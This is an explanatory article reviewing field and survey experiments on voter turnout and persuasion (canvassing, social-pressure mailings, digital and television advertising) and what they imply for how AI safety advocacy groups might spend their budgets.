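# What field experiments on political persuasion imply for AI policy advocacy

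## What a field experiment on political influence measures

Since the late 1990s, political scientists have used field experiments to measure how much campaigning and lobbying change what voters and legislators do. In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose who receives a real political contact in their ordinary setting and who does not. The contact might be a canvasser's visit, a phone call, a letter, an advertisement or a meeting with a lobbyist. The researchers then compare the two groups' votes, opinions or decisions. Few of these experiments have been about artificial intelligence (AI), so predictions about AI policy have to draw mostly on work about other subjects.

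This research can help advocates decide how to spend a budget. A group that wants laws on the safety of advanced AI can buy advertisements, send canvassers to voters' doors, get people to call their legislators, or pay staff to brief legislators directly, but it cannot afford all four at full scale. In December 2026, three proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, were before the US Congress, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would also require safety frameworks and incident reporting from developers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of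 Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

### From a contact to a law

Whatever the group buys relies on a chain of events. A contact changes someone's opinion, which leads that person to act, for example by voting or calling a congressional office. The action changes a legislator's position, and when enough legislators have changed theirs, they pass a law. A briefing starts with the legislator, and a call campaign among people who already agree skips the change of opinion.

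Researchers usually test one link at a time, and success at one link may not carry over to the next. Magee (2020) gives an example in *Experiments in Advocacy*. The political scientists Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people on behalf of an environmental cause. Some received a standard message, and others received the same message with an added paragraph on how climate change threatened either their food supply or their health. Both added paragraphs moved opinion in the direction the group wanted, but they also reduced the number of people who signed its petition, by 15% for food and 13% for health.

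Other experiments test a later step, which is getting people who have already joined a group to act. Hahrie Han, whose work Magee also reviews, tested emails that asked the 3,750 members of a healthcare reform organisation to sign a pledge. Among those who got the standard appeal, 3.7% signed, compared with 11.0% of those whose email repeated their own earlier survey answers. That is a large gain, but it doesn't show whether the pledges influenced any legislator.

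The last link, from a campaign to a federal law, is the hardest to test. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. A researcher can choose at random which legislators get a briefing, but there is no second Congress without the campaign to compare with the first. Any claim that a campaign caused a federal law therefore has to rest on evidence other than a randomized experiment.

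### Why random assignment is necessary

Groups that do not run experiments often judge a campaign by comparing the people they reached with the people they missed. Selection bias makes this comparison misleading, because people who answer the phone, open the door or accept a meeting differ from people who do not, and would have behaved differently even without the campaign.

A phone campaign before the 2002 midterm elections shows how large the error can be. Two commercial phone banks called about 60,000 households in Iowa and Michigan with a short, nonpartisan reminder to vote. They reached about 25,000 people, or 41.8%, and public records later showed who had voted. Arceneaux, Gerber and Green (2005), in *Comparing Experimental and Matching Methods Using a Large-Scale Voter Mobilization Experiment*, had picked the households at random from about 1.9 million, so they could check other methods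 against a reliable estimate of the calls' effect on turnout.

*Case Study 2*, a teaching text from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised evaluation, compares five analyses of this campaign. The results are in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A rise from 50% to 51% is one percentage point, or 2% in relative terms.

| Comparison | Apparent effect on turnout, in percentage points |
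|---|---|
| People reached: turnout in 2002 against turnout in 1998 | 17.9 |
| People reached against people called but not reached | 10.8 |
| The same two groups, adjusted for age, past voting and other traits | 4.6 |
| The same two groups, by how much their turnout rose after 1998 | 1.9 |
| Random assignment | 0.4 |

The before-and-after figure of 17.9 includes the effects of everything that changed between two elections, not only the calls. Turnout also rose by 9 points among people who never picked up. The figure of 10.8 is flawed because people who picked up were on average five years older than people who did not, and had voted more often in the past. Statistical adjustment for such traits helps, but it can't account for traits that nobody recorded, such as a willingness to listen to a stranger.

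Arceneaux and colleagues matched people the callers had reached with unreached people of the same age, sex, household size, location and voting history, and found exact matches for more than 90% of them. The resulting estimate was still more than five times the experimental one. In *A Cautionary Note on the Use of Matching to Estimate Causal Effects*, Arceneaux, Gerber and Green (2010) then applied the same technique to a pre-election call that urged people to wear seat belts. Matching made that call, too, appear to increase turnout by a very large amount. The most likely explanation is that people who will listen to a call about seat belts are also more likely to vote.

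The choice of method has mattered in practice. EGAP's *Brief 22*, from a research network on governance and politics, recounts a dispute over an earlier experiment in New Haven, Connecticut. Kosuke Imai believed the randomisation had failed, so he analysed the data as if the experiment had not been randomised, and found that phone calls had a fairly large effect. Alan Gerber and Donald Green reanalysed their own data and again found no effect. The dispute affected whether campaigns should keep paying for phone banks.

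Random assignment deals with the problem before the campaign begins. The researchers take a list of voters and randomly choose whom the campaign will try to contact. The campaign leaves the rest alone, as a control group. Because only chance separates the two groups, they are similar on average in every trait, including those nobody measured. In one part of the Iowa sample, for example, the average age was 55.8 in both groups, and 73.2% of one and 73.4% of the other had voted in 2000. Any later difference in turnout must come from the calls or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance would usually produce.

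A lobbying group faces the same difficulty. Suppose legislators who attended its AI briefing later backed its bill more often than those who declined. The legislators who attended probably already leaned toward the group's position, so without random assignment the group cannot know how much of the difference the briefing caused.

### The two kinds of effect

Researchers randomly choose whom a campaign tries to contact, but many of those people will be out or will hang up, so researchers report two figures. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference in outcomes between everyone assigned to the campaign and everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not contact took place. The effect on those reached, which academic papers call the complier average causal effect, is the average effect among people the campaign actually contacted.

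An invented example shows how the two relate. An AI safety group draws 20,000 names from the voter rolls, assigns 10,000 at random to canvassing and keeps 10,000 as a control group. Its canvassers reach 25% of the people on their list, so 2,500 people have the conversation. A later survey of everyone finds that 51% of the canvassing group and 50% of the control group support a licensing law for advanced AI. The intention-to-treat effect is 1 percentage point, or 100 extra supporters among 10,000 people. If the 7,500 people whom the canvassers missed think exactly what they would have thought anyway, all 100 extra supporters must be among the 2,500 who had the conversation:

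effect on those reached = intention-to-treat effect ÷ share reached = 1 point ÷ 0.25 = 4 points

Here is one set of opinions that would produce these totals:

| Support for the law | People who open the door (25%) | People who do not (75%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing group | 60% | 48% | 51% |
| Control group | 56% | 48% | 50% |

If the group compared the people its canvassers reached with the people they missed, it would see 60% against 48% and claim an effect of 12 points. Eight of those points were there before anyone knocked. In a real study of this kind the researchers never see the 56%, because nobody knocked on the control group's doors and so nobody knows who would have opened them. The division recovers the 4 points without that number. (A placebo design, in which canvassers visit the control group about an unrelated subject, does identify those people.)

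The division is valid only under an assumption that statisticians call the exclusion restriction. As EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains, the outcome for a person who would never receive the contact must be the same whether that person is in the treatment group or the control group. Researchers can easily violate this assumption by accident. If canvassers hang a leaflet on the door when nobody is home, and the leaflet persuades a few people, the division attributes that persuasion to the conversations and the estimate of 4 points is too high. Arceneaux and colleagues give the example of a researcher who surveys only the treatment group before an election, since the survey itself may affect who votes. The simple division also assumes that canvassers stay away from the control group and that the people they talk to do not persuade anyone in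 it.

The intention-to-treat effect is the better guide to what another canvass of a similar list would yield, because a group also pays for the knocks that nobody answers. The effect on those reached is better for comparing a conversation at the door with a phone call, because the two methods reach different shares of a list. But this second effect holds only for the kind of people who open the door, so a group that spent more to catch the other 75% at home could not count on moving them by 4 points.

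Both figures are uncertain, and researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect 95% of the time over many repetitions of a study. In the invented canvass, the interval around the 1 point runs from about −0.4 to 2.4. The interval around the 4 points runs from about −1.5 to 9.5, because dividing by 0.25 multiplies both the estimate and its uncertainty by four. Even with 20,000 people in its study, the group could not rule out that its canvass had no effect.

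The phone experiment was far larger, so its interval is narrower, from −0.6 to 1.3 points around the estimate of 0.4. The calls may have had a small effect, but nothing near 10.8 points. J-PAL labels the 0.4 an intention-to-treat effect, but in the original paper it is the effect on those reached. Multiplying it by the share the callers reached, 41.8%, gives an intention-to-treat effect of less than 0.2 points.

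Studies of opinion often use a scale instead of a yes-or-no question and report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers on a 100-point scale of support for AI regulation have a standard deviation of 25, a message that raises the average by 2.5 points has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 5 percentage points. Readers can use this unit to compare studies that used different scales, but it does not show whether anyone changed sides.

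### Field experiments and survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to see a message and measure their answers, usually right away. This is cheap and quick, and it suits a group that wants to compare many wordings. The randomisation is as sound as in a field experiment, but the setting is different. Coppock and Green (2015) list four things that typically vary between laboratory and field studies: the subjects, the context in which they receive the message, the kind of message, and how researchers measure the outcome.

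Several of these differences tend to make effects larger in surveys. A respondent has agreed to take part and sees the whole message, while a voter at home may throw the letter away. The respondent usually answers within minutes, before the effect can fade, and answering takes less effort than calling a legislator. Competition also tends to reduce effects outside surveys. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, regard it as obvious that persuasion is weaker in real, competitive settings than in surveys. They argue that voters close to an election have already heard the arguments they care to retain, and that a candidate's party label outweighs most of what a campaign could add.

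Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared the effects of information in survey experiments with the effects of real government announcements. They ran three national survey experiments on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and on immigration, at about the time of announcements on the same topics. In the surveys, information increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes. The real announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. They did affect people who had come across the same facts in the media, but the effects were smaller than in the surveys and sometimes in the opposite direction. Inattention therefore seems to explain only part of the gap, although the researchers did not control who followed the news.

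Field experiments are closer to a real campaign, but most measure only a small part of one. Enos and Fowler (2015) point out that nearly all experiments on voter turnout compare a single contact with no contact, while a modern campaign may contact the same voter dozens of times. The effects of repeated contact might add up, or voters might tire of it. The comparison also leaves out the effect of opponents' replies because, as Kalla and Broockman note, an opposing campaign that does not know who is in which group cannot direct its reply at the treatment group alone. If AI companies responded to a safety group's advertisements with a larger campaign, it would reach the treatment and control groups alike, and the experiment could show a gain for the safety group while overall public opinion moved against it.

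## Getting supporters to vote

Mobilisation means getting supporters to act, and voting is the action that researchers have studied most. American states keep public records of who voted in each election, though not of whom they voted for, so researchers don't need surveys to find out whether each person in an experiment voted. According to Gerber in *Getting Out the Vote Is Tougher Than You Think*, about 200 such experiments show that the usual methods raise turnout by a low single-digit number of percentage points.

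### Conversations and plans

Much of this work goes back to an experiment in New Haven before the November 1998 election, which Gerber and Green (2000) reported in *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*. They randomly assigned about 30,000 registered voters to receive nonpartisan appeals in person, by mail, by phone or in some combination, or to receive none. Canvassing raised turnout substantially and mail raised it slightly. Phone calls had no effect, though Kosuke Imai later disputed that finding. EGAP notes that most later experiments also find personal contact especially powerful.

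In 2013, Donald Green, Mary McGrath and Peter Aronow combined 71 canvassing experiments in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise studies. *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe* reports their estimate that canvassing raised turnout by 2.5 percentage points among the people it reached, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 3.3.

Phone calls looked more effective in later work than they had in New Haven, at least when volunteers made them. Mann and Haenschen's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* re-analysed 240 American experiments that Green and Gerber had collected. In even-year general elections, volunteers raised turnout by 2.3 percentage points among the people they reached, and paid callers by 0.7. Volunteers may do better because they sound less hurried and less scripted. But the comparison is between separate experiments,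 so differences in the voters and the elections may also have contributed to the gap.

A conversation might also work because it helps people plan. Someone who intends to vote can still fail to because they lack a free hour or a ride to the polling place. David Nickerson and Todd Rogers tested this in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (2010), with 287,228 people before the 2008 Democratic primary in Pennsylvania. Some callers only encouraged people to vote, while others also asked what time they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. The planning questions raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points among people reached, while encouragement alone had no significant effect. The entire increase came from households with a single eligible voter, perhaps because people who live with other voters already make plans together.

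### Social pressure

In most early experiments, the choice of argument made little difference to turnout. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, found a message that made a large difference. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, they sent each of four mailings to about 20,000 households, from a sample of 180,002, and sent nothing to the rest. All four mailings urged people to do their civic duty and vote, and three added increasing amounts of social pressure.

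| Mailing | What the researchers added to the appeal | Turnout | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.7% | |
| Civic duty | Nothing | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| Observation | A notice that researchers would check who voted | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| Own household | The household's voting record, with an update to follow | 34.5% | 4.9 |
| Neighbours | The neighbours' records as well, with an update to follow | 37.8% | 8.1 |

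These are intention-to-treat effects. Each neighbours mailing cost 30 cents, which worked out to $1.93 per extra vote. At the time, canvassing cost roughly $20 per extra vote and phone banks cost $35 or more.

To explain the result, the researchers started from a standard model in which a citizen votes if

pB + D > C

Here p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is what the citizen gains if the better candidate wins, D is the reward from the act of voting, and C is its cost in time and effort. In a large electorate p is close to zero, so the decision depends on whether D exceeds C. Gerber and his co-authors split D into the private satisfaction of doing one's duty and the pride or shame of having others know. Pride and shame matter more when other people are likely to find out, and each successive mailing made that seem more likely. The mailings had about as strong an effect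 on people who voted often as on people who voted rarely, after the researchers adjusted for how much each group's turnout could change.

A recent re-analysis suggests that the effect was also widespread across ages. *The Reach of Treatment Effects* (2026) ordered the households by age and looked for age ranges in which the neighbours mailing had no effect. With 95% confidence, no such range contained more than 3.6% of the sample.

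However, Michigan was a favourable place for the test because few races on the ballot were in doubt and only 17.7% of the state's registered voters took part. The researchers also excluded people who had not voted in the 2004 presidential election, so the result applies to occasional voters and not to people who never vote.

A much larger experiment in 2014 found a smaller effect. Six days before the midterm elections, the Voter Participation Center, a nonpartisan group, mailed letters in 17 states. Each letter showed whether the recipient had voted in the past four general elections and compared that record with the typical voter's in the state. *The Generalizability of Social Pressure Effects on Turnout Across High-Salience Electoral Contexts* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016) compared 1.84 million people on the mailing list with 128,000 randomly left off it. The letter raised turnout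 by 0.7 percentage points, from 31.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 0.8. Most earlier experiments with similar letters had found increases of 1.6 to 4.8 points. The estimate was positive in 15 of the 17 states, so social pressure seems to work in a busy general election, but much less than in a quiet primary.

### Why effects shrink in high-turnout elections

Mann and Haenschen found that effects were 33% to 76% smaller in high-turnout elections than in low-turnout ones for every method they could compare. They counted even-year general elections, in which Americans elect the House of Representatives, as high-turnout and all others as low-turnout. The table gives their averages as intention-to-treat effects, based on the shares of people campaigns can now expect to reach at the door or by phone.

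| Method | Share reached | Low-turnout elections, in points | High-turnout elections, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-pressure mail | | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Canvassing | 25–30% | 1.1–1.4 | 0.8–0.9 |
| Text messages to strangers | | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Other mail | | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Volunteer phone calls | 10–12% | 0.4 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Paid phone calls | 6% | 0.1 | under 0.1 |

Some of these averages rest on little evidence. Only five experiments tested social-pressure mail in high-turnout elections, and only 40 of the 240 experiments took place in presidential years. In those years, ordinary mail raised turnout by 0.05 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. Many of the canvassing and phone studies are also old, and a conversation may not have the same effect today.

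Mann and Haenschen offer two reasons why contacting voters has a smaller effect in big elections. People who stay home even then tend to care less about politics and are harder to mobilize. Voters also hear from many campaigns in these elections, so one more contact adds less.

The Michigan and 2014 experiments help to separate these explanations. Turnout without any mailing was almost the same in both, 29.7% and 31.2%, so a shortage of nonvoters to mobilise does not explain why the 2014 letter did worse. Gerber, Huber and colleagues found gains of 0.7 points among people who voted less often than was typical for their state and 0.4 points among people who voted more often, so the letter did not work only on regular voters. Competition from other campaigns is therefore a likelier cause, although the letters also differed. The 2014 analysis covered only people who were the sole registered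 voter at their address, so nobody else at home was likely to see the record.

Other evidence also points to competition between contacts. *Finite Population Inference for Factorial Designs and Panel Experiments with Imperfect Compliance* (2026) re-analysed calls to 26,974 college-age voters before the 2004 presidential election. Calls from volunteers and calls from a professional phone bank each raised turnout, but getting both raised it about as much as getting one. Vote Forward's volunteers wrote to nearly a million voters in 2025. Its *2025 Results* reports that letters still raised turnout, but worked best on people who had not recently received one.

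*Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe* found no strong relationship between turnout and the size of canvassing's effect, in either Europe or the United States. But *Getting the Message Out* (Fortier-Chouinard, Bodet and colleagues, 2022) found that mail works significantly better in primaries. The two findings are compatible if the effects depend on how many other campaigns are competing for the voter's attention, which turnout measures only roughly.

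### The objection that social pressure angers people

People who feel pushed sometimes do the opposite of what they are told, which psychologists call reactance. Richard Matland and Gregg Murray argue that this happens in politics too. Their study found that social pressure can turn voters against the candidate who applies it, according to *Using social pressure to drive voter turnout often backfires* (Dolan, 2013). In Michigan, many people who received the neighbours mailing phoned the number printed on it and demanded to be taken off the list.

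Defenders of the method can answer that turnout rose anyway. The Michigan researchers knew of the work on reactance and left open whether the mailings would raise or lower turnout, and the harshest one raised it most. Anger doesn't seem to have put people off voting later, either. *Social Pressure and Voting* (Rogers, Green and colleagues, 2017) tested the neighbours mailing in a high-profile election and found that it still raised turnout in the presidential election several months later. In Michigan, however, the effect had faded by the 2008 presidential election, according to J-PAL.

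Campaigns can also send a gentler letter, which shows people their own voting record without exposing it to their neighbours. Earlier studies that Gerber, Huber and colleagues review suggest that people mind this letter less. It also produces fewer votes, so campaigns have to weigh turnout against goodwill.

These replies are convincing about turnout but less so about Matland and Murray's concern, which was what voters think of the sender. A group that exists only to raise turnout may be able to tolerate some resentment, but resentment is probably a bigger problem for an AI safety group that later wants the same people to call their legislators.

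### Digital advertising

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of a whole campaign. Most turnout experiments, as Enos and Fowler noted, study a single contact. During the 2020 presidential race, the left-leaning organisation Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It targeted voters in five closely contested states who seemed persuadable and paid little attention to politics, and withheld the advertisements from a random control group. People in the treatment group got an average of 754 advertisements each.

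The campaign had no detectable effect on average turnout, with an estimate of −0.06 points and a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 among people who leaned toward Trump. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant, and neither change was large compared with its margin of error. The campaign cost $4.46 per voter in its audience, according to the *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, about fifteen times the price of a Michigan mailing.

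Acronym's campaign aimed to change minds, so it did not directly test advertisements that ask people to vote. Still, most studies of social media advertising and turnout have found no effect, according to a short review in *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023). Kalla and Broockman also found that persuasive contact does not reliably get a candidate's supporters to vote. A group that buys advertisements about AI policy should therefore not count on them to raise turnout as well.

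### From extra votes to net votes

Extra votes help a candidate only if most of them go to that candidate. If a campaign's conversations raise turnout without changing anyone's choice, its net gain is

net votes = conversations × effect on those reached × (2 × share supporting your side − 1)

Suppose canvassers hold 1,000 conversations, each conversation raises the chance of voting by 5 percentage points, and 60% of the people they talk to support their candidate. The conversations produce 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 extra votes, 30 for the candidate and 20 for the opponent, for a net gain of 10. The formula gives the same answer, since the bracket equals 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and 50 × 0.2 = 10.

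The share of supporters therefore matters as much as the quality of the conversation. At 90% support, the same 50 votes produce a net gain of 40, and at 50% they produce no net gain. Below 50%, the campaign helps its opponent. If each extra vote costs $20, a net vote costs $100 at 60% support and $25 at 90%. With the 3-point effect that Mann and Haenschen report for canvassing in high-turnout elections, 1,000 conversations at 60% support would net only about six votes. To have that many conversations, canvassers would have to try to reach 3,300 to 4,000 people.

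The formula assumes that contact changes turnout equally among supporters and opponents. Acronym's campaign may have been an exception. If it did raise turnout among supporters and lower it among opponents, it gained net votes without changing total turnout.

For a group that wants AI legislation, the share in the formula has to be the share who will vote for the group's preferred candidate, which can be very different from the share who favour regulating AI. If everyone on a list of infrequent voters wants strict rules for AI developers but they vote by party, half for each, turning them out would produce no net votes for either candidate. Turning out a list drawn from one party would produce net votes for that party's candidate, which helps the group only if that candidate is also the better one on AI.

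Turnout work would thus advance AI policy only if the group could identify infrequent voters whose choice of candidate would depend on the issue, and it is uncertain whether many such voters exist. The closest model is probably the Environmental Voter Project, which looks for environmentalists who seldom vote. Its *Overview of Experiments Testing the Impact of Volunteer Postcards*, which covers trials from 2022 to 2025, reports that handwritten postcards raised turnout among infrequent voters when they stressed what the reader stood to lose and added some social pressure. An AI group could easily copy the postcards, but it would first need a comparable list of infrequent voters who care about AI policy. The experiments suggest using such a list in primaries and other low-profile elections.

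## Changing which candidate people vote for

A campaign that turns out one more supporter gains one vote. If it wins over someone who was going to vote for the opponent, the opponent also loses a vote and the margin moves by two. Kalla and Broockman make this case for persuasion in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*. But when they reviewed 49 studies, they concluded that in general elections, where a Republican usually faces a Democrat, the best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising is zero.

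### Forty existing studies and nine new ones

Kalla and Broockman tried to collect every public study that credibly estimated how contact or advertising affects Americans' choice of candidate. They began with an existing list, circulated it on academic mailing lists and asked most of the researchers on it what was missing. They found 40 studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television and online advertisements. Most were randomised, and a few relied on natural experiments. They also heard of at least five more experiments that had found no effect and that nobody had written up.

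Where they could, Kalla and Broockman used the effect on the people reached, which sometimes required guesswork. Their *Online Appendix for The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact* describes a canvass in two Pennsylvania legislative races with an intention-to-treat effect of −6 points. The campaign had recorded reaching about 10% of its list, but the original researchers thought that was too low, so Kalla and Broockman assumed 20%. Dividing by that rate gave an effect of −30 points, with an interval from −60 to 0.4. Estimates this noisy carry little weight in an average.

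Eight of the existing studies tested personal contact close to a general election. Their average effect was −2 points, with an interval from about −5 to 1, which was too imprecise to establish much. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies, seven of them randomised, in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, the community affiliate of the AFL-CIO, a large federation of labour unions.

Working America first mailed voters an invitation to an online survey, which asked dozens of questions on many subjects so that voters would not connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then visited the people who had answered, giving some a message about the candidates and others a placebo contact. Both scripts opened identically, so the researchers could compare only people who had come to the door. In the persuasive version, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and whom they planned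 to vote for, then explained that Working America did not belong to any party and described the candidates' records on the voter's issue.

If these conversations failed, the canvassers were probably not to blame. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. It also raised turnout in North Carolina in 2016 by nearly 2 points, 43% more than expected from earlier canvassing experiments.

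### What the studies found

The averages below cover the 40 existing studies and come from Kalla and Broockman's July 2017 preprint. They match the published text, which gives the first average as about 1 voter in 800.

| Election and timing of contact | Average effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, within two months of the vote | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
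| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

The estimate for the last two months is the most reliable. Even if the true effect were at the top of its interval, a campaign that contacted a third of all voters once would move the margin by less than 0.4 points. The result also holds in experiments that randomised whole precincts and used official vote counts instead of interviews, where the effect averaged −0.02 points.

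The new canvassing studies also found average effects close to zero. In the randomised studies that measured effects within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a percentage point against Working America's candidates. When Kalla and Broockman combined their late-campaign studies with earlier studies of personal contact, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

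The evidence on early contact is weaker than Kalla and Broockman's description of it as "clearly positive". The interval includes zero unless they drop one study, of a statewide campaign that tested seven kinds of advertising, which raises the average to 3.16. They rely more on four studies that followed voters over time, covering mail, television and two canvasses. Early contact raised support by 3 to 6 points when researchers measured it immediately. By the later surveys, none of the four effects was distinguishable from zero, and the television effect had gone within a week. Three of the campaigns made the same kind of contact again close to the election, and it had no detectable effect even when measured immediately.

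That is good evidence that the effects fade, but early persuasion did not always work to begin with. Working America's August canvass in Ohio increased support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the same conversations had no measurable effect on support for the party's presidential candidate. A June canvass had no detectable effect on the Senate race, though its margin of error was wide.

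Primaries, in which voters choose a party's nominee, look more promising. Kalla and Broockman call the effects there clear and significant, although their own figure shows an average of 4.51 points with an interval from −1.40 to 10.42. One study of a county commission race raises that average a lot. Its estimates were about 18 points for volunteers' calls and visits and 42 for visits from the candidate, all very imprecise. The two most precise estimates among the primary studies are 1.4 points for mail and 0.4 for automated calls. Kalla and Broockman assume that the true effect differs from study to study, so their average gives imprecise studies more weight than precision alone would. Weighting only by precision would give an average of about 1.2 points, with an interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.8. Persuasion in primaries therefore probably works, but 4.51 points is a poor guide to its usual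 effect. The 11-point effect in Philadelphia is separate evidence that a good canvass can do much better, although by the last week of that campaign the estimate was 9 points and no longer statistically significant.

### Why contact fails near a general election

Kalla and Broockman's explanation has three premises:

1. By the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard from the news most of the information they care to retain, so a canvasser has little to add.
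2. Most voters agree with their party on the issues where they have a view. Facts about the candidates' positions therefore rarely give them a reason to cross party lines, and the party cue on the ballot is enough to settle their choice.
3. A campaign can also try to change which considerations voters have in mind, for example by talking about jobs instead of immigration. This works less well once voters have heard the other side's arguments and can see the party label.

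If all three hold, contact just before a general election should fail. Contact should work better if it comes before the news coverage does, or if the ballot has no party labels to choose between. The premises lead to these predictions:

| Election | Party cue? | Close to the vote? | Will contact persuade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Yes | Yes | No |
| General | Yes | No | Yes, but the effect will decay before the vote |
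| Primary or ballot measure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Primary or ballot measure | No | No | Yes, but the effect may decay before the vote |

The predictions concern contact and advertising only. A candidate who changes position, or who gets different news coverage, might still change many votes.

Competition between campaigns could also explain the failures, even if party labels played no part. Kalla and Broockman reply that nearly all the primaries and ballot measures they studied were competitive too, and contact still had effects there (3.23 points on average for ballot measures). Too many visits don't explain the failures either. In an election-day survey in their appendix, only 24% of people whom Working America had not canvassed recalled any in-person contact, while 92% recalled television advertisements.

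An experiment in North Carolina compared races with and without party labels at the same doors. After talking about the presidential and Senate races, canvassers left leaflets about the governor's race, which had party labels, and a state Supreme Court race, which did not. The leaflets raised support for the court candidate by about 9 points and for the candidate for governor by about 3.5, but only the effect on the court race was statistically significant. The larger effect in the race without party labels fits the theory, but the difference is probably within the margin of error.

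The court race also differed in that few people know much about judicial candidates. The effects of party loyalty and prior knowledge are hard to separate, because voters usually have both a party label and plenty of information. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tried to separate them during the 2020 presidential race. If loyalty is the obstacle, voters should resist new facts about either candidate. If voters instead weigh each fact against what they already know, facts about the less familiar candidate should move them more. Joe Biden was less familiar than Donald Trump, who had been president for four years.

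According to Grossmann's *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, four survey experiments with 113,742 respondents in total showed that the right information could persuade voters, particularly specific information about Biden. Party labels were present throughout, so a label alone does not make persuasion impossible. The argument therefore depends somewhat more on the first premise and less on the second. But these were survey experiments, so a real campaign might achieve less with the same facts.

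### Finding the voters who can be persuaded

Concentrating on independents would not have helped in Working America's experiments. The average effect among independents, including those who lean toward a party, was −0.12 points, with an interval from about −5 to 5.

Some campaigns did find persuadable voters, but only after unusual effort. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with a group that supported abortion rights. The group first surveyed voters to find those who shared its view. Many of them did not realise that the Republican incumbent often disagreed with them, so the group sent a mailing about his record only to them. The mailing corrected their beliefs and moved their votes by 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.6. The incumbent was out of step with his state, people had firm views on the issue, and the mailing list left out everyone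 the message might have annoyed. Most voters don't answer surveys, so a group can build such a list for only a small part of the electorate.

Working America used experiments to decide whom to canvass. It canvassed a random sample early, looked for the kinds of people who had responded, and then sent its canvassers mostly to similar people. In North Carolina, its leaflet attacked the Republican governor over the cost to the state of a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. To the organisation's surprise, the leaflet appeared to move Black voters toward the Democrat and white voters away, so it took many white voters off its canvassing list.

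Kalla and Broockman report that this method produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race, and 9.3 more in another state's Senate race, than targeting by polls and intuition would have. Both figures measure the gain over a worse list, not the full effect of a conversation. They estimate that the retargeted canvass itself had an effect of 2.75 points in Ohio's presidential race, with an interval from 0.30 to 5.20. The effect was not distinguishable from zero in either state's Senate race.

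The retargeted canvass was also not randomised. The researchers compared how opinion changed among people the canvassers had reached and people they had not. This comparison is valid only if the two groups' opinions would otherwise have changed in the same way. Kalla and Broockman warn that these exceptions could be flukes, since researchers who search through many groups of voters will usually find a few that seem to respond.

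To copy the Oregon mailing, an AI safety group would need an incumbent whose record on AI differs from what voters assume. It would also need a list of voters who care about AI, as it would for turnout work. The Oregon mailing was about abortion, which is not a close comparison to AI because most people had made up their minds about it long before.

### The dispute over television

Kalla and Broockman had little evidence on television, which takes a large share of campaign money. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020), supplied much more. In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed real presidential advertisements to randomly chosen members of a national sample and a car insurance advertisement to the rest. They ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, with 34,000 people.

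On average, the advertisements improved opinion of the candidate they were meant to help, or lowered opinion of the one they attacked, by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Effects hardly varied with the respondent's party, the sponsor, the tone or whether the state was closely contested. Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average concealed large effects that cancelled out.

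The two studies found effects of similar size, but it is less clear that they agree on timing. Kalla and Broockman's theory implies that advertisements work better in primary season. Coppock and colleagues found that general-election advertisements did slightly better on favourability, by 0.123 points according to the paper's *Errata*, though the difference was not significant. Effects on vote choice shrank as the election approached, as the theory predicts, but only one version of the analysis showed this clearly. Their experiments were too imprecise to settle the question.

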